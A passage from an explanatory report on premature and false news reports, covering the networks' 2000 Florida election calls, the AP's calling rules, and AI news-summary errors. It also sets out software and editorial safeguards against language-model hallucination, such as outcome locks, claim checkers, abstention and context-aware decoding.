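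The networks still raced to be first even though they shared data. The Los Angeles Times' *TV News Badly Embarrassed by Bad Calls* reports that someone in CNN's newsroom shouted "MSNBC's called it!" at 2:17, a minute before CNN called Florida too. At NBC, Sheldon Gawiser, who ran the decision desk (the team that decides when to make a call), repeatedly asked VNS's editorial director why the network couldn't go ahead. When he got no reason to wait, he looked at the data again and NBC called Florida for Bush, which VNS itself never did. NBC should have looked for enough evidence to make the call, rather than a reason to delay it.

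The AP had also hired about 5,000 people to collect totals at county election offices across the country, and its Florida count was running ahead of VNS's. In that count, Bush's lead fell from 56,486 at 1:47 to 30,513 at 2:16 and about 19,000 at 2:30. Newspaper editors with deadlines were calling to ask why the AP hadn't named a winner. Its Washington bureau chief, Sandy Johnson, asked Will Lester, who had covered Florida elections for 11 years, whether they could call the state. "You can't do it," he replied. At 3:11 the AP told its members that Bush's lead was down to about 6,000 and that the uncounted votes could still reverse it.

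The AP's own count was not completely independent, since its Volusia figures came from the same county office. Boccardi said the correction had not reached the AP's count either when the networks made their calls. But the AP's totals were more up to date, and its staff knew where the missing votes were. Earlier in the evening, when it relied on VNS's projections, the AP had made the same mistake as everyone else.

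The networks could have used the AP's count as a check, but none of them subscribed to its special election wire. At 3 a.m., Mitofsky's colleague Joe Lenski was looking up the AP's totals on Yahoo. ABC believed on election night that VNS had built the AP's numbers into its system, and learned later that VNS had not.

### What the reviews changed

CNN asked three outsiders to investigate: Joan Konner, a former dean of Columbia's journalism school, the retired journalist James Risser and the political commentator Ben Wattenberg. They accused the networks of staging "a collective drag race on the crowded highway of democracy", according to PBS NewsHour's *Election Night Errors* (2001). The panel wanted CNN to call states only from counted votes, and to stop using both exit polls and sample precincts for this purpose. CNN didn't go quite that far. Its new rules were:

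- CNN would not use exit polls to call close races, though it could still use them when one candidate had a large lead as the polls closed.
- It would not project a winner before all of a state's polls had closed.
- It would not project a winner if the margin was below 1%, even after officials had reported all the votes.
- It would pay for a second set of sample precincts in the closest states, as a check on VNS.

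CNN's chairman, Tom Johnson, told Congress that these standards would have prevented both Florida calls. He was right about the second call, but only narrowly. Bush's lead in VNS's data was about 0.9% of the vote, so a few thousand more false votes might have pushed that lead over the limit.

The case for waiting until all polls in a state close is weaker. Waiting for the Panhandle would have delayed CNN's call by about five minutes, and Gore still had a solid lead in the models at 8:40, according to ABC's records. This rule mainly addresses a different complaint, that early calls discourage people from voting. The restriction on exit polls would have helped more, but the first sample precincts also pointed to Gore, and CNN continued to allow calls based on those.

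CBS's 87-page review concentrated more on who makes the decision. CBS News' *Election Night* summarizes its recommendations, and the hearing record gives them in full. A senior manager would head the decision desk, report to the president of CBS News and be able to wait even when competitors had already called a race. The desk would apply a stricter standard in the closest races and compare VNS's numbers with those from the AP and state election offices. CBS also proposed describing some states as "leaning" towards a candidate, so that presenters would have something accurate to say before a call. The network agreed to adopt all the recommendations.

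CBS and NBC disagreed about where their analysts should work. CBS's analysts had worked three floors from the studio and missed news from Florida, so the review recommended moving them into the studio. NextTV's *Coulda, shoulda* reports that NBC wanted to isolate its analysts from the pace and competition on the set. ABC, like NBC, chose to isolate its analysts and decided to keep televisions out of its decision rooms.

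Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different kinds of information. Analysts should hear that a county has found an error or that the AP's count differs from VNS's. Hearing that Fox has called the state gives them almost no new information if Fox is using the same data. A desk could be in the studio without access to other networks' calls, or elsewhere with a reporter passing on news from the counties.

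The House committee questioned the panel, RTI, VNS, the AP and the heads of the networks on 14 February 2001. Its chairman, Billy Tauzin, had earlier accused the networks of bias, but he announced that investigators had found no evidence of intentional slanting. They found that VNS's exit polls had overestimated Gore in 34 states and Bush in 15. RTI suggested that people who refuse to answer exit polls could account for some of this error, since about half the voters interviewers tried to question in 2000 did not take part.

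The network heads accepted responsibility and supported a single closing time for polls across the country, which Congress has never adopted. Boccardi objected to the hearing itself. He agreed that the media had made "terrible mistakes", but said that fixing them was a job for editors, not legislators.

### Later elections and the AP's present rule

The networks were more careful with exit polls in the next presidential election, in 2004. Early exit polls favouring John Kerry in Florida and Ohio leaked onto websites, but Bush won both states. Smolkin reports that journalists studied the numbers privately but the networks avoided them on air. Dan Rather advised his viewers to "Beware of certitude". By then the networks had closed VNS, whose system had failed again in the 2002 elections. They replaced it with a new shared exit poll, so they still depended on a common supplier.

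Fox called Arizona for Joe Biden on election night in 2020, and the AP did so a few hours later, while the other large networks waited more than a week. Biden's lead shrank to about 10,500 votes, or 0.3%, but he won. His win doesn't settle whether the early calls were justified. CNN eventually called Arizona when the margin was well below 1%, so it had evidently dropped that part of its 2001 rules.

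The AP now says that it calls a race only when the trailing candidate has no way to catch up. OPB's *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years* (2024) says that the AP analyzes the latest counts and "a variety of other election data", so the rule doesn't limit the AP to counted votes. Action News Jax's explainer for the 2026 elections gives the same standard. According to WBUR (2024), the AP also says that other organizations' calls don't affect its own. The same explainer cites 2000 as a race that the AP declined to call. The AP did decline to call the presidency that year, but the explainer omits its call of Florida for Gore.

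The AP followed the rule in Wisconsin's 2024 Senate race, waiting until 1:42 p.m. the day after the election to declare that Tammy Baldwin had beaten Eric Hovde. By then, Yoon (2024) explains, Hovde could have caught up only by winning nearly every uncounted vote, and many of those came from strongly Democratic parts of Wisconsin.

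## Safeguards that can be built into the software

A program can block publication until a record confirms the event, enforcing the kind of hold that failed on Bloomberg's obituary of Steve Jobs. Several other newsroom rules have software counterparts. Researchers have tested some of these counterparts, mostly on question answering rather than on match reports or verdicts.

### A lock on outcome sentences

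To lock outcomes, the program records each event's status, such as "scheduled", "in progress" or "finished", and only an official feed can change it. Another component searches each draft for sentences that state an outcome, for example that somebody has won, died or lost an appeal, and matches each one to an event. If that event isn't "finished", the program withholds the sentence. "Littler favourite to win final" can go out at any time because it doesn't state an outcome.

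The lock does not depend on the model's probabilities, so it blocks a premature report of a win for a 99% favourite just as it does for an outsider. It can also cover denials, since these are also claims about outcomes. For example, ChatGPT said "That didn't happen" about the capture of Nicolás Maduro, with no record to support it.

The capture also shows the lock's main weakness, which is that it relies on a schedule, and raids and sudden deaths don't have one. A newsroom would have to either exempt such events from the lock and lose its protection, or wait for some other record and publish late.

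The component that finds outcome sentences will also make mistakes. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a rule-based filter designed to stop AI programs from saving hearsay in their memory as fact. In a test on 4,800 machine-written sentences from news summaries, it blocked 37.5% of those that all three annotators had called clean, down from 65% before the developers fixed two defects. One reason for the false alarms was that the filter flags text that drops a phrase such as "according to the AP", which news summaries often do for good reason. A lock that looks only for results should raise fewer false alarms because its task is simpler, but it would need its own test.

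### Fields that only a feed can fill

Bloomberg's writer left blanks for the facts that nobody could know in advance. Software can do the same with fields in a template. A template such as "[winner] beat [loser] [score]" produces nothing until a data feed supplies all three values, and no language model chooses the names.

Newsrooms used automated news programs before they had capable language models. The Los Angeles Times's Quakebot writes a short story whenever the US Geological Survey (USGS) reports an earthquake above a certain size. On 21 June 2017, it reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara, but according to LAist, nobody felt anything.

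The earthquake had happened in 1925, and researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been correcting its location. USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* explains that the notification software misread the year as 2025 and sent an alert. Quakebot then correctly filled in its template with the bad data.

This error was not caused by a bias towards the expected outcome. A magnitude 6.8 earthquake is extremely unlikely on any given afternoon, so a system with that bias would have correctly rejected the alert. A template doesn't take into account how likely its data is, which protects true reports of upsets but lets bad data through just as easily.

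Comparing the USGS emails with the USGS website might have caught the false earthquake. It never appeared on the website, according to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*, so a program that checked the site before publishing would have found a discrepancy. This wouldn't catch an error in the underlying measurements, because the error would presumably appear in both places. The newspaper told iMediaEthics that Quakebot posts are "single-source" and that an editor reviews each one.

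Corrections also have to reach the news software. In May 2015 seismic waves from distant earthquakes triggered several false alerts for California. A seismologist quickly deleted them, but a software fault kept the deletion messages from reaching subscribers. A news program that relied on those messages would have left its stories up. Tighter filtering has a drawback too, since USGS has found that stricter quality standards hold back reports of real earthquakes.

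Some newer designs let a language model write freely and then compare the values in its text with the source. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes one that looks for exact and near matches, checks whether related numbers add up, and abstains if the combined score is too low. This should catch an invented match score, but it would probably pass the Littler alert, because "Luke Littler" and "PDC World Championship" were both in the BBC's story. A field called "winner" has the same weakness unless it specifies which match.

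### Comparing the time of the source with the time of the event

The 2017 earthquake alert gave the date of the earthquake as 29 June 2025, as CBS News' *False Alarm* (2017) pointed out. A program could have rejected it without any knowledge of earthquakes, because a report can't describe an event eight years in the future. If the software had kept the right year, a second limit would have been necessary, on how old an event can be and still count as news. Together the two limits are

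$$0 \le t_{\text{source}} - t_{\text{end}} \le w$$

where $t_{\text{source}}$ is the time when the source appeared, $t_{\text{end}}$ is the time when the event ended, and $w$ is the longest acceptable delay. For an earthquake alert, $w$ might be an hour.

The lower limit matters most for a match result. The BBC's semi-final story appeared the day before the final, so it couldn't contain the final's result.

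The software can check whether a source's timestamp is later than the end of the event. This check is easy to run, but passing it only means that the source could contain the result. If an editor corrects a typo in a match preview after the match, the page may get a new timestamp but still have no score. Scheduled end times are also unreliable, so the program should use the actual end time.

Statements about the present need a different version of the rule, because "Maduro is president" has no end time. The program can limit how old a source may be for these statements, and search again if the source is too old. This would have kept ChatGPT from answering the question about Maduro without a search. If the search finds nothing, the program can still give the older information with its date.

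### Abstention and the answers it costs

A program can report that a result isn't known, just as a decision desk can decline to call a state, but deciding when it should do so is difficult. Joren and colleagues used a model to classify whether a set of documents contained enough information to answer a question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human judgements on 93% of 115 cases.

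Models often answer correctly even when the documents are insufficient, so a system that always abstains in such cases loses many right answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the judgement of whether the documents are sufficient with the model's confidence in its answer, and let the operator choose how cautious the system should be. They measured *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, and its accuracy on those questions. On one set of questions, with coverage near 70%, the combination made Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers over 5% more accurate than confidence alone did. Gemma's gain was over 10% at the most cautious settings, but adding the judgement didn't help Gemma on a harder set.

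The gain came at a setting that left about three questions in ten unanswered. A newsroom shouldn't count all of those missing answers as losses, because a system that reads a preview and correctly guesses the winner has still produced a premature alert.

A single score hides this trade-off. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains that overall accuracy treats an abstention as a wrong answer, while a hallucination rate treats it as a right one. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy scores an abstention halfway between a right answer and a wrong one. The paper recommends reporting coverage alongside *risk*, the share of given answers that are wrong.

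In the invented darts example from earlier, the system that always named the likelier winner had a coverage of 100% and a risk of 20%, while the cautious one had a coverage of 60% and a risk of 11%. Answering less often lowered the overall risk, but every answer the cautious system gave in an upset was wrong, so its risk there was 100%.

Developers can train the answering model to abstain, or leave it alone and add a separate program that decides whether to show its answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) tried both with Qwen3-14B. On one set of trivia questions, the separate program let more answers through than an earlier filter and had a lower error rate, though according to the paper this isn't evidence that it would abstain reliably on other data. Where developers can't retrain a model, instructions alone may help. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) instructs the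 model to assess its knowledge before answering.

More elaborate procedures can abstain far too often. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested several systems on 300 real claims, with evidence for each. In the most elaborate system, two models proposed relevant quotations, and ordinary code confirmed that the quotations were in the evidence. A third model then judged what each quotation established, without seeing the first two models' interpretations. This system abstained on almost half the claims and got 153 to 164 right, depending on the models used. A single call to a small model got 186 right, and a majority vote of five calls got 196.

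Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. The systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, because the models could have learned the facts in training. But a newsroom that wants a source for every result can't rely on the model to always withhold a verdict when the evidence is missing.

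### Checking each claim against the source

The networks that misreported the health care ruling needed to compare their banner with the whole opinion. A *claim checker* automates that comparison by testing whether each claim in a summary follows from the source. The software can then delete or rewrite the claims that fail. The checker needs the full document, including any pages that the summarizer never received.

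Current checkers are good but make frequent mistakes. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, compared them on 12 sets of claims using macro-F1. This measure averages a checker's scores for supported and unsupported claims, and it falls when the checker misses errors or raises false alarms. A perfect score is 100. GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1, FaithLens, a much smaller model trained for the task, averaged 86.4, and the older MiniCheck averaged 80.7. On the two sets of news summaries, FaithLens scored 84.9 and 79.0, and MiniCheck scored 70.0 and 72.7. A newsroom could afford to check everything, since 1,200 checks cost about $15 with GPT-5.2 and 10 cents with FaithLens.

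These aren't error rates, and scores from different tests are hard to compare. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) show that the same output can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on how annotators marked the errors and which formula the testers used.

A checker's false alarms become a serious problem when most of the summaries are correct. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 summaries are false, and a checker catches 90% of the false ones but also objects to 10% of the true ones. It will stop 18 false summaries and 98 true ones, so fewer than one objection in six will be right. An audit reported in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found a similar problem. A checker raised 606 objections to answers about heart treatment, but only 284 concerned real hallucinations, and 235 were the checker's own mistakes. When it objected to the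 same point in answers from all four versions of the system, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 26% when it objected to only one version.

A more worrying weakness is that the checker may be biased toward the same expected outcomes as the summarizer. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four large models could list every unsupported statement in a summary, and the best reached an F1 score of only 0.67 out of 1. The models tended to pass statements that agreed with their stored knowledge, even when the source didn't contain them. One test summary credits a darts player with a "BDO world title", but the source only quotes him calling himself world champion and doesn't name the organization. A checker that has learned who ran which championship could easily miss that addition, and it might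 also miss an unsupported claim that the favourite won.

A second model doesn't necessarily fix this. In Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment, judging the quotations with a larger model, or with one from another model family, didn't make the verdicts more reliable or more independent.

A plain word search can check an answer against its source without being influenced by the expected outcome. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, tested one on passages in which researchers had replaced the correct answer with another name. The search flagged 99.5% of the answers that repeated the original name from memory. A model checking its own answer, and a separate model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, each flagged about 54% to 55%. But the search did so well because the original name was usually no longer in the passage. A report of an upset still contains the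 favourite's name, as the loser, so a word search would accept "Littler won" even when the report says he lost.

Some tools show the reader which passage supports each statement. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 2 of 15 answers from NotebookLM, which does this, compared with 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini. The sample is too small to prove much, and the tools differed in other ways, but citations at least make errors easier to find.

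### Making the model follow the source more closely

The checks so far act on finished text, whereas *context-aware decoding* changes how the model chooses each word. Shi, Han and colleagues introduced it in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) after noticing that models ignored new information. Given a text saying that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, the model LLaMA still answered that Argentina had won it twice.

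The software runs the model twice for every word, once with the source text and once without it. Each run gives every possible word a score, which the software normally converts into a probability. The method combines the two scores:

$$\text{adjusted score} = (1+\alpha)\times\text{score with source} - \alpha\times\text{score without source}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and a value of zero gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the source contradicted what the model had learned in training.

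Suppose a report says Van Gerwen beat Littler in the final, and the model is about to write the winner's name. For simplicity, these invented scores cover only two words.

| | Littler | Van Gerwen | More probable name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the report | 3.0 | 1.0 | Littler, 88% |
| Score with the report | 2.0 | 1.6 | Littler, 60% |
| Adjusted, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.5 | 1.9 | Van Gerwen, 60% |
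| Adjusted, $\alpha = 1$ | 1.0 | 2.2 | Van Gerwen, 77% |

The report moved the model towards Van Gerwen, but not far enough. The correction extends that movement until the right name comes out ahead.

In the terms of Bayes' rule, the method raises the likelihood ratio to a higher power:

$$\text{adjusted odds} = \text{prior odds} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{1+\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the source counts twice, as if two independent reporters had filed the same story. This is useful when a model gives a clear report too little weight. But it would make the odds even after the vague report from earlier, which should leave the favourite ahead by 2 to 1. If the source has no bearing on the result, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the correction does nothing, so it can't stop a model from filling a gap with the favourite. The correction might even have made the Littler alert more likely,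 because a story about his semi-final win makes "Littler" and "won" more probable.

On one set of news summaries, the method raised LLaMA-30B's score on an automatic test of factual accuracy from 76.8 to 87.8. On questions with swapped names, it raised the model's share of correct answers from 9.6% to 37.7%. These models are now very old, and later work found that the method can also make correct answers wrong. In one case, a passage said that a basketball team had "the two longest winning streaks" and that the longest was 111 games. Asked how many games in a row the team had won, the model answered 111 with ordinary decoding and "two" with the method.

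Several successors are designed to avoid this. AdaCAD (2025) weakens the correction when the scores with and without the source are similar. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) uses separate corrections for the passage and for the instruction to follow it. Accept-or-Repair, the method that uses the word search, keeps any answer whose words occur in the passage and applies the correction only to the rest. The two 2026 papers report tests on the same six models, which have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the change in points compared with ordinary decoding.

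| Method | Passages that contradict the model | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Two separate corrections | +7.2 | +0.8 |
| Accept-or-Repair | +12.5 | +2.3 |

Accept-or-Repair spoiled only 4 of 24,639 correct answers on ordinary passages, which is a good reason to check answers before correcting them. But as with the word search, its advantage may shrink when both possible winners appear in the text. When the passage lacked the answer, the two separate corrections also raised the share of "unknown" replies from 44.1% to 50.0%, though the other half of those questions still got some other reply.

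All of these count as gains only if the source is right. In the tests with altered passages, a model earns a point for repeating the false name. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, counted the same behaviour as an error, using questions that the model could answer correctly and passages with a false answer. When a passage said that the capital of France is Lyon, for example, the models answered Lyon. Ordinary decoding gave the true answer at most 5.25% of the time, and context-aware decoding and its older successors gave it less than 3.5% of the time for every model.

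Their own method compares how confident the model is with and without the source, and moves back towards stored knowledge when the model is more confident without it. This raised correct answers to between 16% and 33%, but reduced one model's accuracy on an ordinary set of questions from 60% to 48%. The method looks risky for news because a model can be very confident about who was president last year, and that confidence is not evidence of who is president this morning. Who published a report is a better guide to whether it should be believed than the model's confidence.

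Jiang and colleagues' method and the other corrections need the model's word probabilities, so a newsroom can't use them with a commercial service that returns only text. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark for such techniques, includes correct, conflicting and irrelevant passages. Testing on all three is a sensible minimum for anyone choosing a technique.

### The Littler headline, step by step

Suppose a phone's summarizer has received the BBC's semi-final story and drafted "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". Before showing the alert, the software looks for the event the draft describes. The table shows what happens if it correctly finds the final and what happens if it picks the semi-final by mistake.

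| Check | Matched to the final | Matched to the semi-final |
|---|---|---|
| Has the event finished? | No, so block | Yes, so pass |
| Does the winner field contain Littler? | No, it is empty, so block | Yes, so pass |
| Did the source appear after the event? | No, so block | Yes, so pass |
| Does the claim follow from the story? | No, so block | No, so block |

The first three checks all depend on matching the draft to the right event, so they fail together if that step fails, much as five networks did when they shared one supplier of election data. That leaves only the claim checker, which might miss a false report that the favourite won. The matching would be more reliable with a fixed rule that a sentence saying somebody won a tournament always refers to its last match.

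After blocking the draft, the software could replace it with a template filled in from the semi-final's record, such as "Luke Littler beats Stephen Bunting in semi-final", and run the checks again. If nothing passes, it can display the BBC's full headline. The original notification is already on the phone, so the reader loses only some brevity.

Context-aware decoding does not belong in this pipeline, because the story already favoured Littler. Development should include a swapped-outcome test, which changes the winner in both the data feed and the article to check that the pipeline would report a Van Gerwen win.

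Once the feed marks the final as finished and names Littler as the winner, a new alert with the same six words can pass every check. The morning's draft would still fail, even though it is now true, because its source predates the final.

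## Safeguards that depend on people, time and responsibility

A newspaper editor can read a prepared story before anyone publishes it. Mail Online had only two versions of its Knox story, and one person could have checked both in a few minutes. Apple's news summaries are much harder to review because each phone condenses whatever alerts its owner has missed. As Willison understands it, a small Apple model on the phone writes them. If a news app sends ten alerts in a day, someone could miss any of 45 runs of two or more consecutive alerts. The publisher's editors never see the summaries, and Apple could only show them to a reviewer by collecting people's notifications.

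Willison concluded that it is irresponsible to leave headline summaries to a language model without human review. Requiring that review would in effect ban summaries made separately on each phone. The publisher's staff could instead write a very short version of each headline, which every phone could display unchanged. They would need to write only one short text per alert, however many people received it.

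Summaries attached to articles are easier to review because everyone sees the same one, but there are still many of them. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles produced by three web browsers. A person reading one summary a minute would need 689 hours, or about 17 working weeks. The study used a language model to check them instead. In an average summary, 2.5% of sentences contradicted the article, so a human reviewer would have spent most of those weeks reading sentences with no such error.

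### What reviewers miss

People miss many errors in fluent machine-written text. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports, and 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors properly. Some must therefore have edited a draft without correcting the error.

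A run of correct output can make reviewers less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

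Those suggestions were categories rather than sentences. The review found no study that directly tested whether fluent text makes the effect stronger, though it describes this as plausible. A news editor would probably see far more than ten good summaries before the first false one.

*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) describes a newsroom study in which five student journalists used an AI tool for 14 weeks to turn articles into short videos. An editor reviewed the results and traced 11 of the 15 major problems and 15 of the 19 minor ones to the tool. The students had spoken the problem lines on camera, including "a little bird told me", and their typical explanation was "I guess it seemed OK".

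Most of the problems concerned tone or clarity, not false facts. The study still supports having someone other than the writer review the text, because the editor noticed problems the students had accepted. But it counted only the problems the editor found, so it can't show how many she missed.

Human review sometimes works very well. It cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes. A misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, so these errors are probably easier to spot than a false statement that reads well. *For the record* also warns that omissions are especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice what is missing. The Littler alert may have been an omission, if the software dropped "semi-final of the".

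A false report of the expected outcome is also harder for a reviewer to catch, because the reviewer probably expects the same outcome. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, records that the New York Times published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. He had never said those words, but they presumably sounded like him, so an editor who asked only whether the quotation was plausible would have let it through.

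More specific questions seem to help reviewers find errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who assessed AI answers about research papers rarely noticed invented citation details on their own, and one did so only because the software got that expert's own name wrong. When the experts worked from a list of error types, various kinds of invention were among the errors they found most often. For news results, the list could be as short as two questions, which an editor can answer without knowing anything about darts: which sentence in the source gives this result, and had the event ended when the source appeared?

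### Bloomberg's corrections and Politico's live summaries

In January 2025, Bloomberg began putting three AI-written bullet points at the top of its articles. *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025) quotes a New York Times report that Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of these summaries by late March. In one case, the article correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but the summary was wrong about when a broader tariff action would come.

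Best of AI's *Bloomberg's AI-Generated News Summaries Had At Least 36 Errors Since January* (2025) reports Bloomberg's claim that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards. If Bloomberg had corrected all of the other 1%, 36 corrections would mean it had published only 3,600 summaries, or about 40 a day. It probably published more than that, in which case either fewer than 1% of the summaries failed or some bad ones went uncorrected. The published figures don't show which.

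Bloomberg also said that its subject experts evaluate the summaries "to continuously refine" the model, as quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Bloomberg's Use of AI Summaries for Articles Leads to Numerous Corrections*. This may improve future summaries, but it doesn't stop a false one from being published in the meantime.

Politico published some AI summaries without human editing during its live coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. In November 2025, an arbitrator found that the company had placed them high on its homepage, outside its normal publishing system, and had not corrected their factual errors. He ruled that Politico had broken a union contract that required human oversight and 60 days' notice of significant new AI tools. These details come from the union's press release, *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*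 (NewsGuild, 2025).

The union won the case and had good reason to stress the errors, but its release doesn't mention a premature result. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often live summaries report expected outcomes. It is better evidence about responsibility. Politico already had editors and written standards, but its managers launched a product that bypassed both. The journalists could challenge this because their contract gave them the right to, but the process was slow. They filed their first grievances in August 2024, Politico used the live summaries again that October, and the ruling came more than a year later. After months of further negotiation, the company agreed not to revive the feature, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

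### Having a program do the review

A program runs the same check on every summary, while an editor may tire after 500 correct ones or skip a check on a busy night. A simple date comparison would have flagged Mitch Albom's column, which his editors let through.

Software could also catch other mistakes that people make. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) examines corrections to newspaper articles at the Japanese publisher Nikkei and tests whether language models can find such errors. Typical errors included wrong units and wrongly converted Japanese characters, which tests of AI-written text usually leave out.

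An automated check that never tires is only useful if it is good at finding errors. Comparing two dates is very reliable, but having a language model look for errors is much less so. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had models review model-written code, documents and scripts under several arrangements. No arrangement caught more than half of the factual errors, or more than 18% of the errors that depended on context. Repeating the review in the same session didn't seem to improve detection overall.

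The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study may have done no better, since only a quarter to a third of them dealt properly with the errors, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. The program's practical advantages are that it can read all 41,331 summaries and that developers can run a swapped-outcome test before relying on it, to measure how often it misses a reversed result. A newsroom could test its editors the same way, but probably not on thousands of examples.

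### When two models or two articles agree

Journalists often want a second source before they publish. A software developer might imitate this by asking a second model, but different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

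Agreement between two models is even less informative for a darts final. There is only one possible wrong winner, so if both models are wrong about the winner, they must agree.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on a task much like claim checking, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If $k$ models make errors with an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, their votes contain about as much information as

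$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine votes were worth about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of similar accuracy would be right 99.99% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so models should make fewer errors on a clear match report. They might not be more independent, though, because the panel's nine votes were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes on every task, even though its accuracy ranged from 69% to 93%.

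Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two checkers will both accept a false claim. If each accepts a share $p$ of false claims and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, that happens with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two checkers each accepted 10% of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim only 1% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using a simple program that reads each model's judgement from its internal activity. With those correlations, both checkers would accept 4.2% of false claims if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families.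 Halving the individual error rates of two checkers from the same family would reduce the figure to 2.0%, so in this example it would help more than using different families.

In some of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. But half of all the claims tested were false, because each true claim had a false counterpart. That is a far higher share than in a normal set of news summaries.

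Pairing claims in this way also provides a check that needs no answer key. A developer can ask a model separately whether a report supports "Littler beat Van Gerwen" and whether it supports "Van Gerwen beat Littler". If the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one of them. But the check won't catch a model that reads a report of an upset and accepts only the favourite's win, because its answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. The rest were consistent reversals, and a false report of the expected outcome would probably be among them.

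Two articles may not be independent, because many outlets rewrite the same agency story. *FACTWASH* notes that news summaries drop "according to the AP". Those words may be the only sign that two articles share a source.

Two articles could also come from the same model. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), a detector labelled 9.1% of recent articles as partly or wholly AI-written. The chance that two randomly picked articles would both be in that group is less than 1%, so shared agency copy is probably the bigger problem for now. A good second source, such as a reporter in the arena or the tournament's official results, has its own access to the event.

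### Waiting when speed is a product feature

After the 2000 election, ABC and NBC wanted to shield their analysts from competitors' projections. An automated summarizer is already shielded in this way, but the company that sells it still faces competitive pressure. Jonathan Bright of Britain's Alan Turing Institute said technology firms feel a "huge imperative" to release features first, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Politico's leaders responded to the arbitration ruling by telling staff that "we must adapt quickly", as quoted in Ponsford (2025), *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*.

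An editor can overrule a reporter who is in a hurry, but when managers are in a hurry, something outside the product team has to slow them down. The 60-day notice required by Politico's contract does this for the launch of a tool, but not for each summary. Treating false answers as product defects, as the Tow Center did with ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture, could also discourage haste.

A short delay built into the product is simpler, and users often lose very little by waiting. Apple's feature summarizes notifications that the owner has already missed, so the summary does not have to be immediate. A delay would have left time for slower checks on the Littler alert, though it would not have prevented the alert by itself.

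### Apple's label, suspension and return

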